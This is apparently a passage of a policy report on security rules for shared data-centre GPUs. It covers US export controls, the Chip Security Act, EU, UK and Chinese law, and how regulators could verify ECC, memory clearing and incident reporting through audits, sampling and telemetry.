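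The full conditions followed in January 2025, as part of the wider AI Diffusion Rule. BIS required data centres to meet the high baseline of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, plus nine further controls. An accredited assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The server area could have no windows, and it needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. Operators also had to vet staff, track chips in transit, wipe them at the end of their lives, and install hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering. The tampering requirement would probably have covered the devices that researchers attached to servers' memory in TEE.fail and DDRop.

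One condition required operators to store the weights of the most advanced AI models on devices that no other organisation used. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights. An interface fast enough to leak the whole model within six months could offer only a narrow set of functions.

For a 100 GB model, the six-month limit is about 51,000 bits per second. The GH200's covert channel, at about 8,500 bits per second, would have been well under it.

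BIS wrote these conditions to keep American chips and models out of Chinese hands, and ordinary tenants would have benefited only indirectly. None of the nine extra controls dealt with covert channels or device attestation, and the conditions did not mention ECC. But they show that a government can require yearly outside assessments of a data centre it has no legal power to inspect, as long as the operator wants something in return. The threat of removal was credible, since BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the general validated end user programme at the end of 2025 (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026).

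The data centre conditions had little chance to work because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A new rule formally removed it on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this also ended the data centre programme but not the general programme for trusted buyers.

The new rule is about who a data centre's customers are. BIS (2026) describes it as a way to stop companies getting around chip controls by renting. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H200 performs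 about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s.

The duty also applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) counts the 90 days from 19 November 2026, which makes the deadline 17 February 2027.

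The Commerce Department's export rule could discourage operators from using confidential computing. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule applies even when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company, and a supplier that can't get enough information from a data centre about its customers is presumed to know of a violation. An operator that can't see inside its tenants' workloads has to rely on ownership records and contracts. Katten recommends such checks anyway, so operators can comply with the rule and still use confidential computing, but those worried about violations might prefer tenants whose workloads they can monitor.

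BIS could bring hardware conditions back without writing another regulation by making ECC and attestation a condition of individual licences. The new rule requires these licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions in each case. Data centres inside the United States would not be affected.

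There is also a precedent for independent testing of GPUs. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licences for exports of the H200 and similar chips to China if an American laboratory first tested a sample from every shipment. The laboratory could have no financial stake in the sale, and the application had to describe the buyer's physical security. The tests checked only that the chips were no faster than the exporter had declared. A similar rule could require a Rowhammer test, though that would take far longer. NVIDIA has since stopped selling the licensed H200s, so the procedure is now useful mainly as a model for other rules.

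Any expansion of the remote access rule could be challenged in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that BIS had asked Congress for authority over remote access through the Remote Access Security Act. Congress has not passed the act. A security standard for rented GPUs based on the same authority could be challenged on the same grounds.

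### Location checks on exported chips

The *Chip Security Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after the law passes to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The department would also have a year to study further security mechanisms and another two years to require any it chose.

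Those further mechanisms are the part most relevant to tenants. Under the 2025 text, the department would look for ways to detect and prevent unauthorised "use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which is broad enough to include tamper detection or attestation. If Congress passed that text this month, such a requirement could come as late as the end of 2029. Congress has since amended the bill, and the final version may be narrower.

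FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, which tracks the House bill, records a committee vote of 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others on chip exports to China. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill contained all three, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed them.

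Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence package. Both chambers still have to pass the package, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. Eastland says the current version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for chips sent abroad.

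One way to verify a GPU's location is to time a signal. A server in a known place sends the GPU a random number to sign, as in attestation, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 0.8 milliseconds means the chip is at most 80 km (50 miles) away. A GPU smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre.

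A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but to make it look closer, they would have to extract its signing key and use it on a computer near the server. False alarms are more likely than faked locations, because a slow network also makes a chip look farther away than it is. Older cards such as the A100 cannot sign reports, so their owners would have to use the inventory option.

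### The dispute over backdoors

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that the bill would make American chips less secure. Makers would sell the same chips at home, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could locate GPUs in American military or hospital systems. The centre worries more about a kill switch, because the bill orders a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. It compares the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency designed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in that access the next year, and only one commercial phone used the chip.

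Supporters reply that the bill forbids all this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It adds that a software update could time signals without changing the hardware, and that the software would not have access to the tenant's data or the chip's workload.

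The two sides seem to be arguing about different versions of the bill. The House text of May 2025 includes the study of ways to change how chips work, but not the clause on kill switches. The fund also overstates what that clause does. The clause establishes that the law doesn't require kill switches, but it doesn't ban them, so a chip maker could still add one.

The supporters have the better case on the narrower question of timing signals. The Clipper chip held a key to people's conversations, whereas a location check needs only a signature, which recent NVIDIA cards already produce for attestation. The check does add some risk, because any new code that runs with high privileges can have flaws and outsiders cannot inspect the firmware on NVIDIA's cards. Publishing the check's code would answer much of that objection. The centre is right to worry about kill switches in any later mechanism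 that can slow or stop a chip, because an attacker who took over the mechanism could shut down other people's work.

It is less clear whether tracking would catch many smugglers. The centre points out that a GPU in Singapore could belong to a large American cloud or to a Chinese shell company, and its location would not show which. The fund, however, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and a location check could find those.

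The industry's main objections are feasibility and cost. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's view that the mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He compares the bill with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under arms export rules and led foreign makers to advertise satellites free of American parts. The fund says that NVIDIA itself has called software-based location checks technically feasible, and that prototypes already run on the H100.

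NVIDIA's own conduct has further weakened the objection. Eastland reports that on 30 November the company announced that GPU clouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. NVIDIA had earlier defended such features by saying that the user controls them, which is harder to argue when customers have to install the software.

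None of this separates one tenant from another. The bill defines covered chips by the export control categories for advanced processors, so it probably leaves out workstation cards such as the RTX A6000, the only card on which researchers have defeated ECC.

### Government purchasing

A government can choose the security terms for what it buys. In the US, a cloud company needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme written into law in December 2022, to handle most federal data. FedRAMP's security baselines come from NIST's general catalogue, so they already cover information left in shared resources, but they don't cover ECC. FedRAMP could add requirements for GPUs without a new law. An operator that falsely claimed to meet them could lose its authorisation and face triple damages under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

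The Defense Department goes further for sensitive unclassified data at what it calls Impact Level 5. Its cloud security guide has required physical separation from tenants outside the federal government, though federal tenants may share hardware if software keeps them apart. This is close to a rule against unrelated customers sharing a server. Cloud providers serve this market with dedicated machines at higher prices, which shows the cost of such a rule.

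Defence contractors also have to meet the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has been phased into contracts since November 2025. Its middle level includes a control on data left behind in shared resources. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI systems and write it into contracts. That framework is the most natural place for a US minimum hardware standard, though it would protect only defence work.

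Purchasing rules can also apply to individual components. A proposed rule would ban federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies, including the memory maker CXMT, starting on 23 December 2027, according to the Wiley alert *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that, for critical systems, the ban would extend to products that merely use such electronics. The ban would depend on who made a chip, not on how well it resists attack, but a government that can trace the origin of a memory chip in a server should also be able to ask whether its error correction is on.

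The government's rules for its own data centres are less certain to last. *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that a law on the security and sustainability of federal data centres was about to lapse with no replacement in sight.

Federal purchasing rules bind only operators that want federal customers, and many small GPU clouds sell mostly to start-ups and researchers. But a large cloud that has to change its machines for the government may find it simpler to make the same changes for all its customers.

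### Senator Warner's package and other US bills

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a package of AI bills. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) analyses two of them, and neither sets security requirements for GPUs. One of them, the Secure AI Act, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models 21 days before release, with a fine of at least $100,000 for each day they failed to do so. It would also set up a board based at NIST to decide which models are covered.

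The second bill would require data centres with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to disclose their water and electricity use. Penalties would be up to $50,000 a day for negligent reporting failures and up to $100,000 a day for deliberate ones.

The second bill would be easier to adapt because it already creates a list of large facilities, a yearly report and a daily fine. A few extra questions in the report could cover how the operator shares its GPUs and whether ECC is on. But the bill's 25-megawatt threshold is too high for this purpose. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 25 megawatts would supply roughly 2,500 servers, or 20,000 GPUs, before counting cooling. The small clouds that rent out shares of a single card would mostly fall below the threshold unless they rented space in a larger building, in which case the duty would fall on the building's operator. King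 & Spalding considers the bills unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

Other federal measures have less to do with hardware. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes a patchwork of investment, data and export rules with no single framework for data centres. The Commerce Department can restrict technology from hostile countries in American supply chains and once said it was preparing rules for data centres, but it had not published a draft by June. The permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December requires new data centres to plan for the electricity they will need, according to Neenan's *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (2026).

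### The European Union

The EU has separate laws for products and for the companies that run services, and a data centre GPU comes under both. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies to a GPU sold in the EU, along with its firmware and driver, and puts most duties on the manufacturer. The Act probably doesn't apply to a cloud company that designs its own chips and only rents out time on them, because the company never puts the chips on the market.

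Three requirements in Annex I of the act bear directly on Rowhammer. Where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows they are relevant, a product must:

- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale
- come in a secure configuration by default
- protect the integrity of stored data and report corruption

NVIDIA would find it hard to argue that an A6000 shipped with ECC off meets the second and third requirements. After GPUThor, even one shipped with ECC on might not meet the first. The act would therefore be a good way to make ECC the default on new cards, but it would not stop an operator from switching it off.

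Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, these requirements apply only to units sold from 11 December 2027. Cards already in data centres by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Most products need only the manufacturer's own assessment, but the act requires an outside assessor for hypervisors and container runtimes, the programs that start and run containers. The software that separates tenants may therefore get closer scrutiny than the GPU itself.

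Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and send a first warning within 24 hours. This duty also covers products already on sale. An attack that researchers disclose in confidence doesn't trigger it, so NVIDIA would not have had to report GPUThor during the embargo.

The second law, the NIS2 directive, binds the operator. It covers cloud and data centre companies with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. Renting out GPUs on demand fits its definition of a cloud service, so it covers most established GPU clouds that serve the EU, but it may not cover a start-up with 20 employees. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late.

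A Commission regulation from the same month, 2024/2690, sets out in detail what cloud companies must do under NIS2. It covers network segmentation, patching, separate administration systems and physical access, and it applies directly in every member state. It doesn't mention accelerators. The Commission could amend it to add rules on ECC, clearing GPU memory and disclosing sharing methods. National authorities could then fine an operator that ignored them.

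Certification is another way to make a standard binding. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a draft certification scheme for cloud services in December 2020. Governments argued for years over whether the highest level should exclude companies subject to foreign law, and the scheme was still unfinished when the Commission proposed revising the underlying Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. A cloud certificate would cover the service that runs on the GPU, and a second scheme, based on Common Criteria and usable since February 2025, could certify the GPU itself.

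Both schemes are voluntary, but Article 24 of NIS2 lets the Commission require certain companies to use certified products or obtain a certificate if it finds their security inadequate. Using this power would take longer than amending the 2024 regulation, because someone would first have to write a profile for shared GPUs. The requirement would then bind chip makers indirectly, since operators could buy only certified cards.

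A law can also bind the customer. Germany requires health care providers, insurers and their contractors that process patients' data in the cloud to use only services audited under C5, a catalogue of security criteria from the country's cybersecurity agency. If the medical firm were German, it would have to ask its operator for that audit. A rule for GPUs could work the same way and would exempt operators that handle no sensitive data. However, it would not cover customers whose data no special law protects, such as the game studio.

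### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its version of the EU's earlier network security law after leaving the union. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require cloud companies above the same size to manage risks to their systems, and the Information Commissioner can fine them up to £17 million. The regulations set general duties and don't specify any hardware requirements. The UK's product security law covers only consumer devices, not data centre GPUs.

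The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend regulation to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own use. One megawatt is enough for about 100 eight-GPU servers, so that threshold would cover many more GPU clouds than the American one of 25 megawatts. The bill would let ministers set security requirements through regulations and issue a code of practice. Either could include a GPU baseline without another act of parliament, but the government left much of the detail to the regulations and code.

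### China

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow a classified protection scheme, which sorts systems into five levels by the harm their failure would cause. Operators must register systems at the second level or above with the police. Since January 2026, the maximum fine under the law has been 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

The technical standard behind the scheme, GB/T 22239-2019, comes closer to a hardware minimum than most Western rules. It requires cloud operators to completely clear a virtual machine's memory and storage when reclaiming them. It also describes checking a computer's start-up software from a root of trust, but makes this optional. The standard doesn't mention GPUs, so the assessor would have to decide whether "memory" includes a GPU's registers and local memory.

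China has also used its security laws against a chip maker. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20 and hand over documents. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US export rules. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking on exported chips. It published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. According to press reports that September, the agency then told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

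The agency's question was reasonable, although it had a commercial reason to be suspicious, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. A customer who cannot inspect a card's firmware cannot rule out a hidden function, whether that customer is the medical firm or a Chinese bank.

If the Chip Security Act passes, the United States could require exported chips to have the same feature that could prompt a security investigation in China. Few sales would be at stake at first, because NVIDIA already tells investors to expect no revenue from China. The conflict could spread if other governments share China's suspicion. A minimum standard would help those governments check their suspicions if it required chip makers to publish the code for every remote function and let the owner see when it ran.

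## How could a regulator check that operators comply?

An operator can save money by leaving error-correcting memory (ECC) off, and its tenants may never notice. Outsiders would find it just as hard to tell whether the operator clears memory between tenants or keeps its management network separate. A regulator could collect seven kinds of evidence about these practices.

| Evidence | What it shows | Cost | How an operator could mislead |
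|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and self-declaration | what the operator claims to do | a few days of staff time | lie, or describe a plan as if it were practice |
| Third-party audit | whether controls worked on the machines the auditor saw | hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large audit | pick a lenient auditor, show only good machines |
| On-site inspection | physical security and the real number of servers | inspectors' time and travel | prepare for an announced visit |
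| Attestation reports | identity and firmware of recent GPUs | very little per report | forge the processor's part after a physical attack |
| Continuous telemetry | settings and error counts over time | software on every server | alter the software that collects the data |
| Laboratory tests | how a card model behaves under attack | high per model, but the whole market can share it | rent out other models than it declares |
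| Renting as a customer | what an ordinary tenant gets | rent and a tester's time | recognise the account and give it a better server |

### Declarations and audits

Declarations are the only evidence a regulator could afford to collect from every operator. Each declaration could state how many cards of each model the operator has, how it shares them and whether ECC is on. BIS required a similar inventory in the data centre programme it ended in November. Operators had to report their chips every February and August, including any they had lost or resold, and keep the records for five years. A signed declaration doesn't prove much about the machines, but it lets the regulator punish the operator for a false statement if an inspection later contradicts it.

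An audit adds an outsider who inspects the machines. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a yearly outside assessment of most clouds that serve US federal agencies. The assessor must confirm that each security measure exists and works, and cannot rely only on documents or screenshots. For ECC, this would mean reading the setting on the machine and then checking that the card corrects errors. Under FedRAMP's older approval route, assessors can spread the testing of some controls over three years. GPU Rowhammer attacks have been public for less time than that, so the memory checks would have to be at least yearly.

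Audits are expensive. The US Government Accountability Office's report *Cloud Security* gives cost estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million from eight cloud companies that sought FedRAMP approval between 2020 and 2022. The companies counted different things, and one included only its assessor's fee of about $367,000. If that fee applied to GPU clouds of any size, an operator with 800 GPUs would pay about $460 per GPU and one with 20,000 about $18. A regulator could reserve full audits for the largest operators and the most sensitive work, and rely on spot checks elsewhere.

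The operator usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats independence as a core principle and calls for careful management of conflicts of interest. Under FedRAMP, cloud companies hire their assessors directly, so the programme cannot see what the audits cost. FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* proposed making companies report the price and the hours worked, which could also reveal audits that were too short to be thorough. A regulator could go further by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on operators.

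Auditors also need clear instructions. Two companies told GAO that assessors interpreted the same FedRAMP requirements inconsistently. FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors in a pilot of a more automated process were unsure how deeply to test.

Payment-card rules generally require a full yearly assessment for merchants that handle more than six million transactions a year with one card brand, while smaller merchants can often fill in a questionnaire. A good result can quickly become outdated. The US retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and two months later thieves began stealing card details from its tills, taking about 40 million card numbers. Verizon, which carries out such assessments, reported that only 27.9% of organisations met every requirement at an interim check in 2019.

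### Inspecting the building

Some violations are visible only on site. An inspector can compare the number of servers with the inventory, trace the cables of the management network, and open a server to look for a device attached to its memory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspections could start now because they need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. Its highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, combines short-notice visits with attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

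Cameras can monitor a data centre between inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors install their own cameras and share control of the entrances, so that nobody can add, remove or alter chips unseen. This level of scrutiny suits a treaty between rival states. For a commercial GPU cloud, tamper-evident seals on the servers and a rule that the operator keep its own camera footage for several months would probably be enough.

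Many small GPU clouds rent space in someone else's building, so the regulator would need a right to enter that building as well as the operator's offices.

### How many GPUs to check

An inspector can check a random sample of GPUs instead of opening every server. Suppose an operator has 50,000 GPUs and has left ECC off on 1% of them. The chance that *n* randomly chosen GPUs all have ECC on is 0.99^*n*, which is 37% for 100 GPUs and just under 5% for 299. An inspector who checks 299 GPUs therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one with ECC off.

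To have a 95% chance of finding at least one GPU with ECC off, a regulator would need to randomly sample *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) GPUs, where *p* is the share with ECC off. This is approximately 3/*p*.

| Share of GPUs with ECC off | GPUs to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Once a fleet is large, its size hardly affects the sample needed. A fleet of 500,000 GPUs requires the same sample size as one of 50,000, but for a fleet of 1,000 the sample size at 1% falls to 258.

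If all 299 sampled GPUs have ECC on, that is good evidence that fewer than about 1% of the 50,000 GPUs have it off, though that could still mean several hundred. A careful operator with ECC off on one GPU in a thousand would have a 26% chance of failing the check, so a regulator that finds one bad GPU should test a larger sample before imposing a large fine.

The calculation only works if every GPU has the same chance of selection. An operator that chose the cards would choose good ones. An inspector who took the nearest racks could also get a misleading result, because operators configure servers in batches and mistakes cluster. If all eight cards in each server share a setting, checking 38 full servers covers 304 GPUs but amounts to 38 independent checks. The chance of finding a 1% problem then falls from 95% to 32%. Checking one card in each of 299 servers is better.

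The regulator should itself choose a sample of GPUs to inspect, after the operator has handed over a complete list. An operator could leave its worst servers off the list, so the inspector should also compare the list with purchase records and the racks in the building.

A sample shows only how the GPUs were configured at the time of the check. Changing the ECC setting takes a command and a restart, and some clouds let tenants do it. An operator that knows when an inspection is coming can switch ECC on beforehand. If it leaves ECC off for three months of the year, one surprise check at a random time has a 25% chance of falling in that period. With 12 such checks, the chance that at least one does is 97%. The regulator could therefore check 25 random GPUs at 12 random times a year instead of 300 at once. It would be just as likely to find a permanent problem affecting 1% of GPUs and much more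 likely to find a temporary one.

### Evidence from the machines

A regulator could collect attestation reports from NVIDIA's Hopper and newer cards without a site visit. If the operator used one genuine GPU to produce reports for two servers, the same identifier would appear in both. Ruiloba Portilla points out that this evidence lets governments check security claims without seeing the confidential data behind them. But the reports may not cover ECC, and a physical attack on the server can undermine them.

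To check ECC and sharing methods, a regulator would need regular records, or telemetry, from the operator's own software. FedRAMP has already piloted a similar approach. The pilot rules, in *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required cloud companies to repeat automated security checks every three or seven days, depending on the security level. Assessors had to examine the process that produced the evidence, and could not rely on screenshots or exported settings. FedRAMP found that companies could build the automated checks into their existing tools. Under the certification rules FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, an application must show the state of the service as the company verified it within the previous seven days.

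A GPU operator could send a daily record for each card with its model, ECC setting, driver version, sharing method and error counts. At 200 characters a card, 50,000 GPUs would produce 10 MB a day. These records would reveal honest mistakes soon after they happened, and many of the failures that Nanos and colleagues found at GPU clouds were mistakes. The records would do little to rule out fraud, because the operator runs the software that writes them. Inspectors should compare the cards they sample with that day's records, so that an operator falsifying records would have to do so for every card an inspector might choose.

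### Error counters as a warning of attack

Telemetry might also show a Rowhammer attack in progress. NVIDIA's workstation cards count the errors that ECC corrects. When a card detects an error it can't correct, it retires the affected row of memory and uses a spare after the next reset. Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors or retired rows.

They also found two ways an attack could escape notice. The counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing. Silent errors, the kind that defeated ECC and the IOMMU together, don't trigger a row repair.

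The counter's limit matters less if someone reads the counter often. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues caused about 14,300 flips in each A6000 memory bank in 24 hours, or roughly 600 an hour. If ECC corrected most of them at that rate, the counter would reach 3,000 in about five hours. Hourly readings would show the rise, while a yearly audit would find only a large number that had stopped growing.

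A low count can be misleading too. When ECC is off, the card has no corrected errors to report, so a regulator needs to know the ECC setting to interpret a count of zero. On HBM cards, error correction inside the memory chip can hide flips from the rest of the system. On workstation cards, an attacker can also read the counter and use it to find weak spots. Hiding the counter from tenants wouldn't solve this, because Lin and colleagues could also detect a correction from a small delay in their own program.

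Nobody has published a threshold for distinguishing an attack from a failing card, and Lin and colleagues leave the details of monitoring to future work. For now, a regulator could require operators to record the counters every hour and investigate sudden rises, but should not treat the absence of such rises as proof that a card is safe.

### Renting GPUs as a customer

A regulator can also rent GPUs as an ordinary customer. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters this year, so a small team can cover a large part of the market. An inspector with two accounts could run the tests already described for memory clearing, slowdown by neighbours and access to the management controller.

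ECC is harder to check from inside a rental because the operator controls the software that displays the setting. An inspector could check the usable memory, which ECC reduces from 48 GB to about 45 GB on an A6000, but an operator could imitate this by capping the tenant's memory. A short Rowhammer test would be harder to fake. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found a usable flip in under a minute on each of the four vulnerable workstation models. With ECC on, the card would correct nearly all such flips before the inspector saw them.

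This test gives no information about cards whose bits don't flip, and the inspector should run it only on a whole card with no other tenants. It could crash the card: at the researchers' rate of about one uncorrectable error an hour, a one-minute test would crash an A6000 with ECC enabled about 2% of the time. Most cloud contracts would forbid the test, so the law would have to permit it and require the regulator to tell the operator immediately afterwards.

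Servers that a regulator rents for testing are not a random sample, because the operator decides which server each customer gets. Test rentals can show that an operator broke a rule, but a series of clean rentals is weaker evidence about the whole fleet than a sample chosen by an inspector. To avoid special treatment, the regulator's accounts need ordinary names and payment methods, and ordinary work to run between tests.

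### Testing laboratories

The laboratories that test card models for Rowhammer could be accredited like those that test encryption under FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains that a laboratory first needs accreditation from a national programme. It then tests a manufacturer's product and sends the results to NIST. The laboratory and NIST each charge a fee, and NIST charges extra if a report takes longer to review because it is complex or of poor quality, which gives laboratories a reason to submit good reports.

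The main weakness of the FIPS scheme is the wait for review. NIST's *Modules In Process List* says that a review starts only once the laboratory has paid and staff are available. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks that list, shows that the security engine on Amazon's Nitro cards, used in its cloud servers, took 377 days to get through. It spent 329 days waiting and 48 being worked on by the laboratory and reviewers. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a FIPS 140-3 certificate for a hardware security device can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

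Certification delays can leave companies that are trying to comply without a currently certified product. According to FedRAMP (2026), 285 products were in review and 234 in laboratory testing in July 2026. All certificates under the previous standard became historical on 21 September. Cloud companies still waiting for a new certificate could keep the old product or switch to the new one before it was certified, but had to record either choice as an open vulnerability.

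FedRAMP had a similar backlog and cleared it. FedRAMP (2025) reported that approvals had taken more than a year, and sometimes almost two, with nearly 90 services waiting. The programme put almost all its staff on the backlog and cut the final review to under 30 days. It also changed the purpose of the review from eliminating every risk to giving agencies the information to judge the risks, so the faster reviews may be less thorough.

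A laboratory that tests for Rowhammer should buy the cards it tests from ordinary sellers, because a manufacturer could select its best ones. Operators should be free to install an update at once, and the laboratory could test it afterwards. The sample rule described earlier gives operators 14 or 30 days to install critical fixes, which would be impossible if every new version had to wait a year for a certificate.

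### Reporting incidents

A regulator can inspect for weaknesses but will often learn of a successful attack only if the operator reports it. FedRAMP used to require a report within an hour of any security incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes the new deadlines, which range from 15 minutes for serious incidents in the most sensitive services to one business day for minor incidents in the least sensitive. The operator must then send regular updates and a final report. The duty covers incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data, but no longer covers those with only a potential effect.

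This definition fits GPU attacks badly. If ECC corrects every flip in a Rowhammer attempt, no data changes, so the operator may not have to report the attempt, even though it could be the only warning before the attacker succeeds on another card. If the attacker crashes the card instead, FedRAMP requires only an entry on the company's status page, which covers at least the past 30 days. The regulator might never learn that an attack caused the outage.

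A GPU rule could require operators to report any confirmed breach of a tenant's data to both the tenant and the regulator within an hour. Suspected attacks that failed could go into a quarterly summary. FedRAMP already requires quarterly reports in which a company lists its incidents or confirms that it had none.

Operators also need to report physical tampering quickly. BIS gave data centres 30 days to report theft, loss or tampering during shipment, but a server that gets a new tenant every day could serve 30 more tenants in that time.

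Operators have good reasons not to report their own violations, since a report can lose them customers and bring a fine. Lower penalties for prompt reports would help, as would protection for employees who report violations. Ruiloba Portilla includes this protection among the possible checks, along with anonymous channels and financial rewards, but considers the effect uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small GPU cloud may have only two or three employees who would know that ECC was off.

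### Protecting tenants during a check

An inspector who could read GPU memory could also see the medical firm's letters, but most checks don't require that access. ECC settings, firmware versions and cleaning records contain no customer data, and an inspector can test memory clearing using only their own accounts.

Occupied servers are harder to inspect. If a tenant has rented a server for six months, the inspector can't interrupt its work to check a setting, but an inspector who checked only idle servers wouldn't be choosing at random. Reading the ECC setting through the management controller avoids this problem because it doesn't disturb the tenant's workload. The inspector would also need to know the terms of the rental, because the sample rule allows a tenant with a whole card to switch ECC off.

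A competitor could use hourly telemetry from a customer's GPUs to tell when that customer was training a model. The regulator should therefore receive records identified by card number, without customers' names, and should delete them after a set period.

Some checks need confidential records, such as logs that show which tenants shared a card. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to test AI models using confidential computing, so that the auditor can verify the result without seeing the model or the data. An operator's logs could be checked in the same way. The auditor's program would read them in a protected area and release only the result, for example that no card had two unrelated tenants that month. The auditor would still have to trust the chip maker and find another way to check whether the logs were complete.

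### Operators in other countries

If a tenant in Berlin rents a GPU in Singapore from an American company, a German inspector has no right to enter the data centre. The BIS programme dealt with this by letting operators receive chips only if they cooperated with audits of their records and facilities.

A regulator without that leverage can still use evidence obtained from abroad. Ruiloba Portilla expects attestation to make it easier for AI companies to use foreign data centres, because the companies could verify the machines' security themselves. A regulator can also rent GPUs from anywhere, but running a Rowhammer test on a server in another country could break that country's computer misuse laws, so regulators would need an agreement first.

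Countries could also accept one another's laboratory results. More than 30 already do this for Common Criteria certificates, within limits. A similar agreement for Rowhammer tests would spare manufacturers from paying for the same test in every market. Accepting foreign audits of operators is riskier, because an operator could move to the country with the most lenient auditors.

### Who has the skills

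Few people can do all of this work. Testing GPU memory requires expertise in chip security, checking a cluster requires knowledge of cloud networks, and opening a server to look for tampering requires a third skill.

Existing schemes are already short of staff. In September 2025 FedRAMP called hiring and keeping qualified people its biggest risk, with nearly ten full-time positions open during a federal hiring freeze. NIST says more encryption products are now awaiting validation than manufacturers, laboratories and its own programme have the staff to handle. Automation can help. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration system in which laboratories submit structured test evidence, so that reviewers spend less time on each case.

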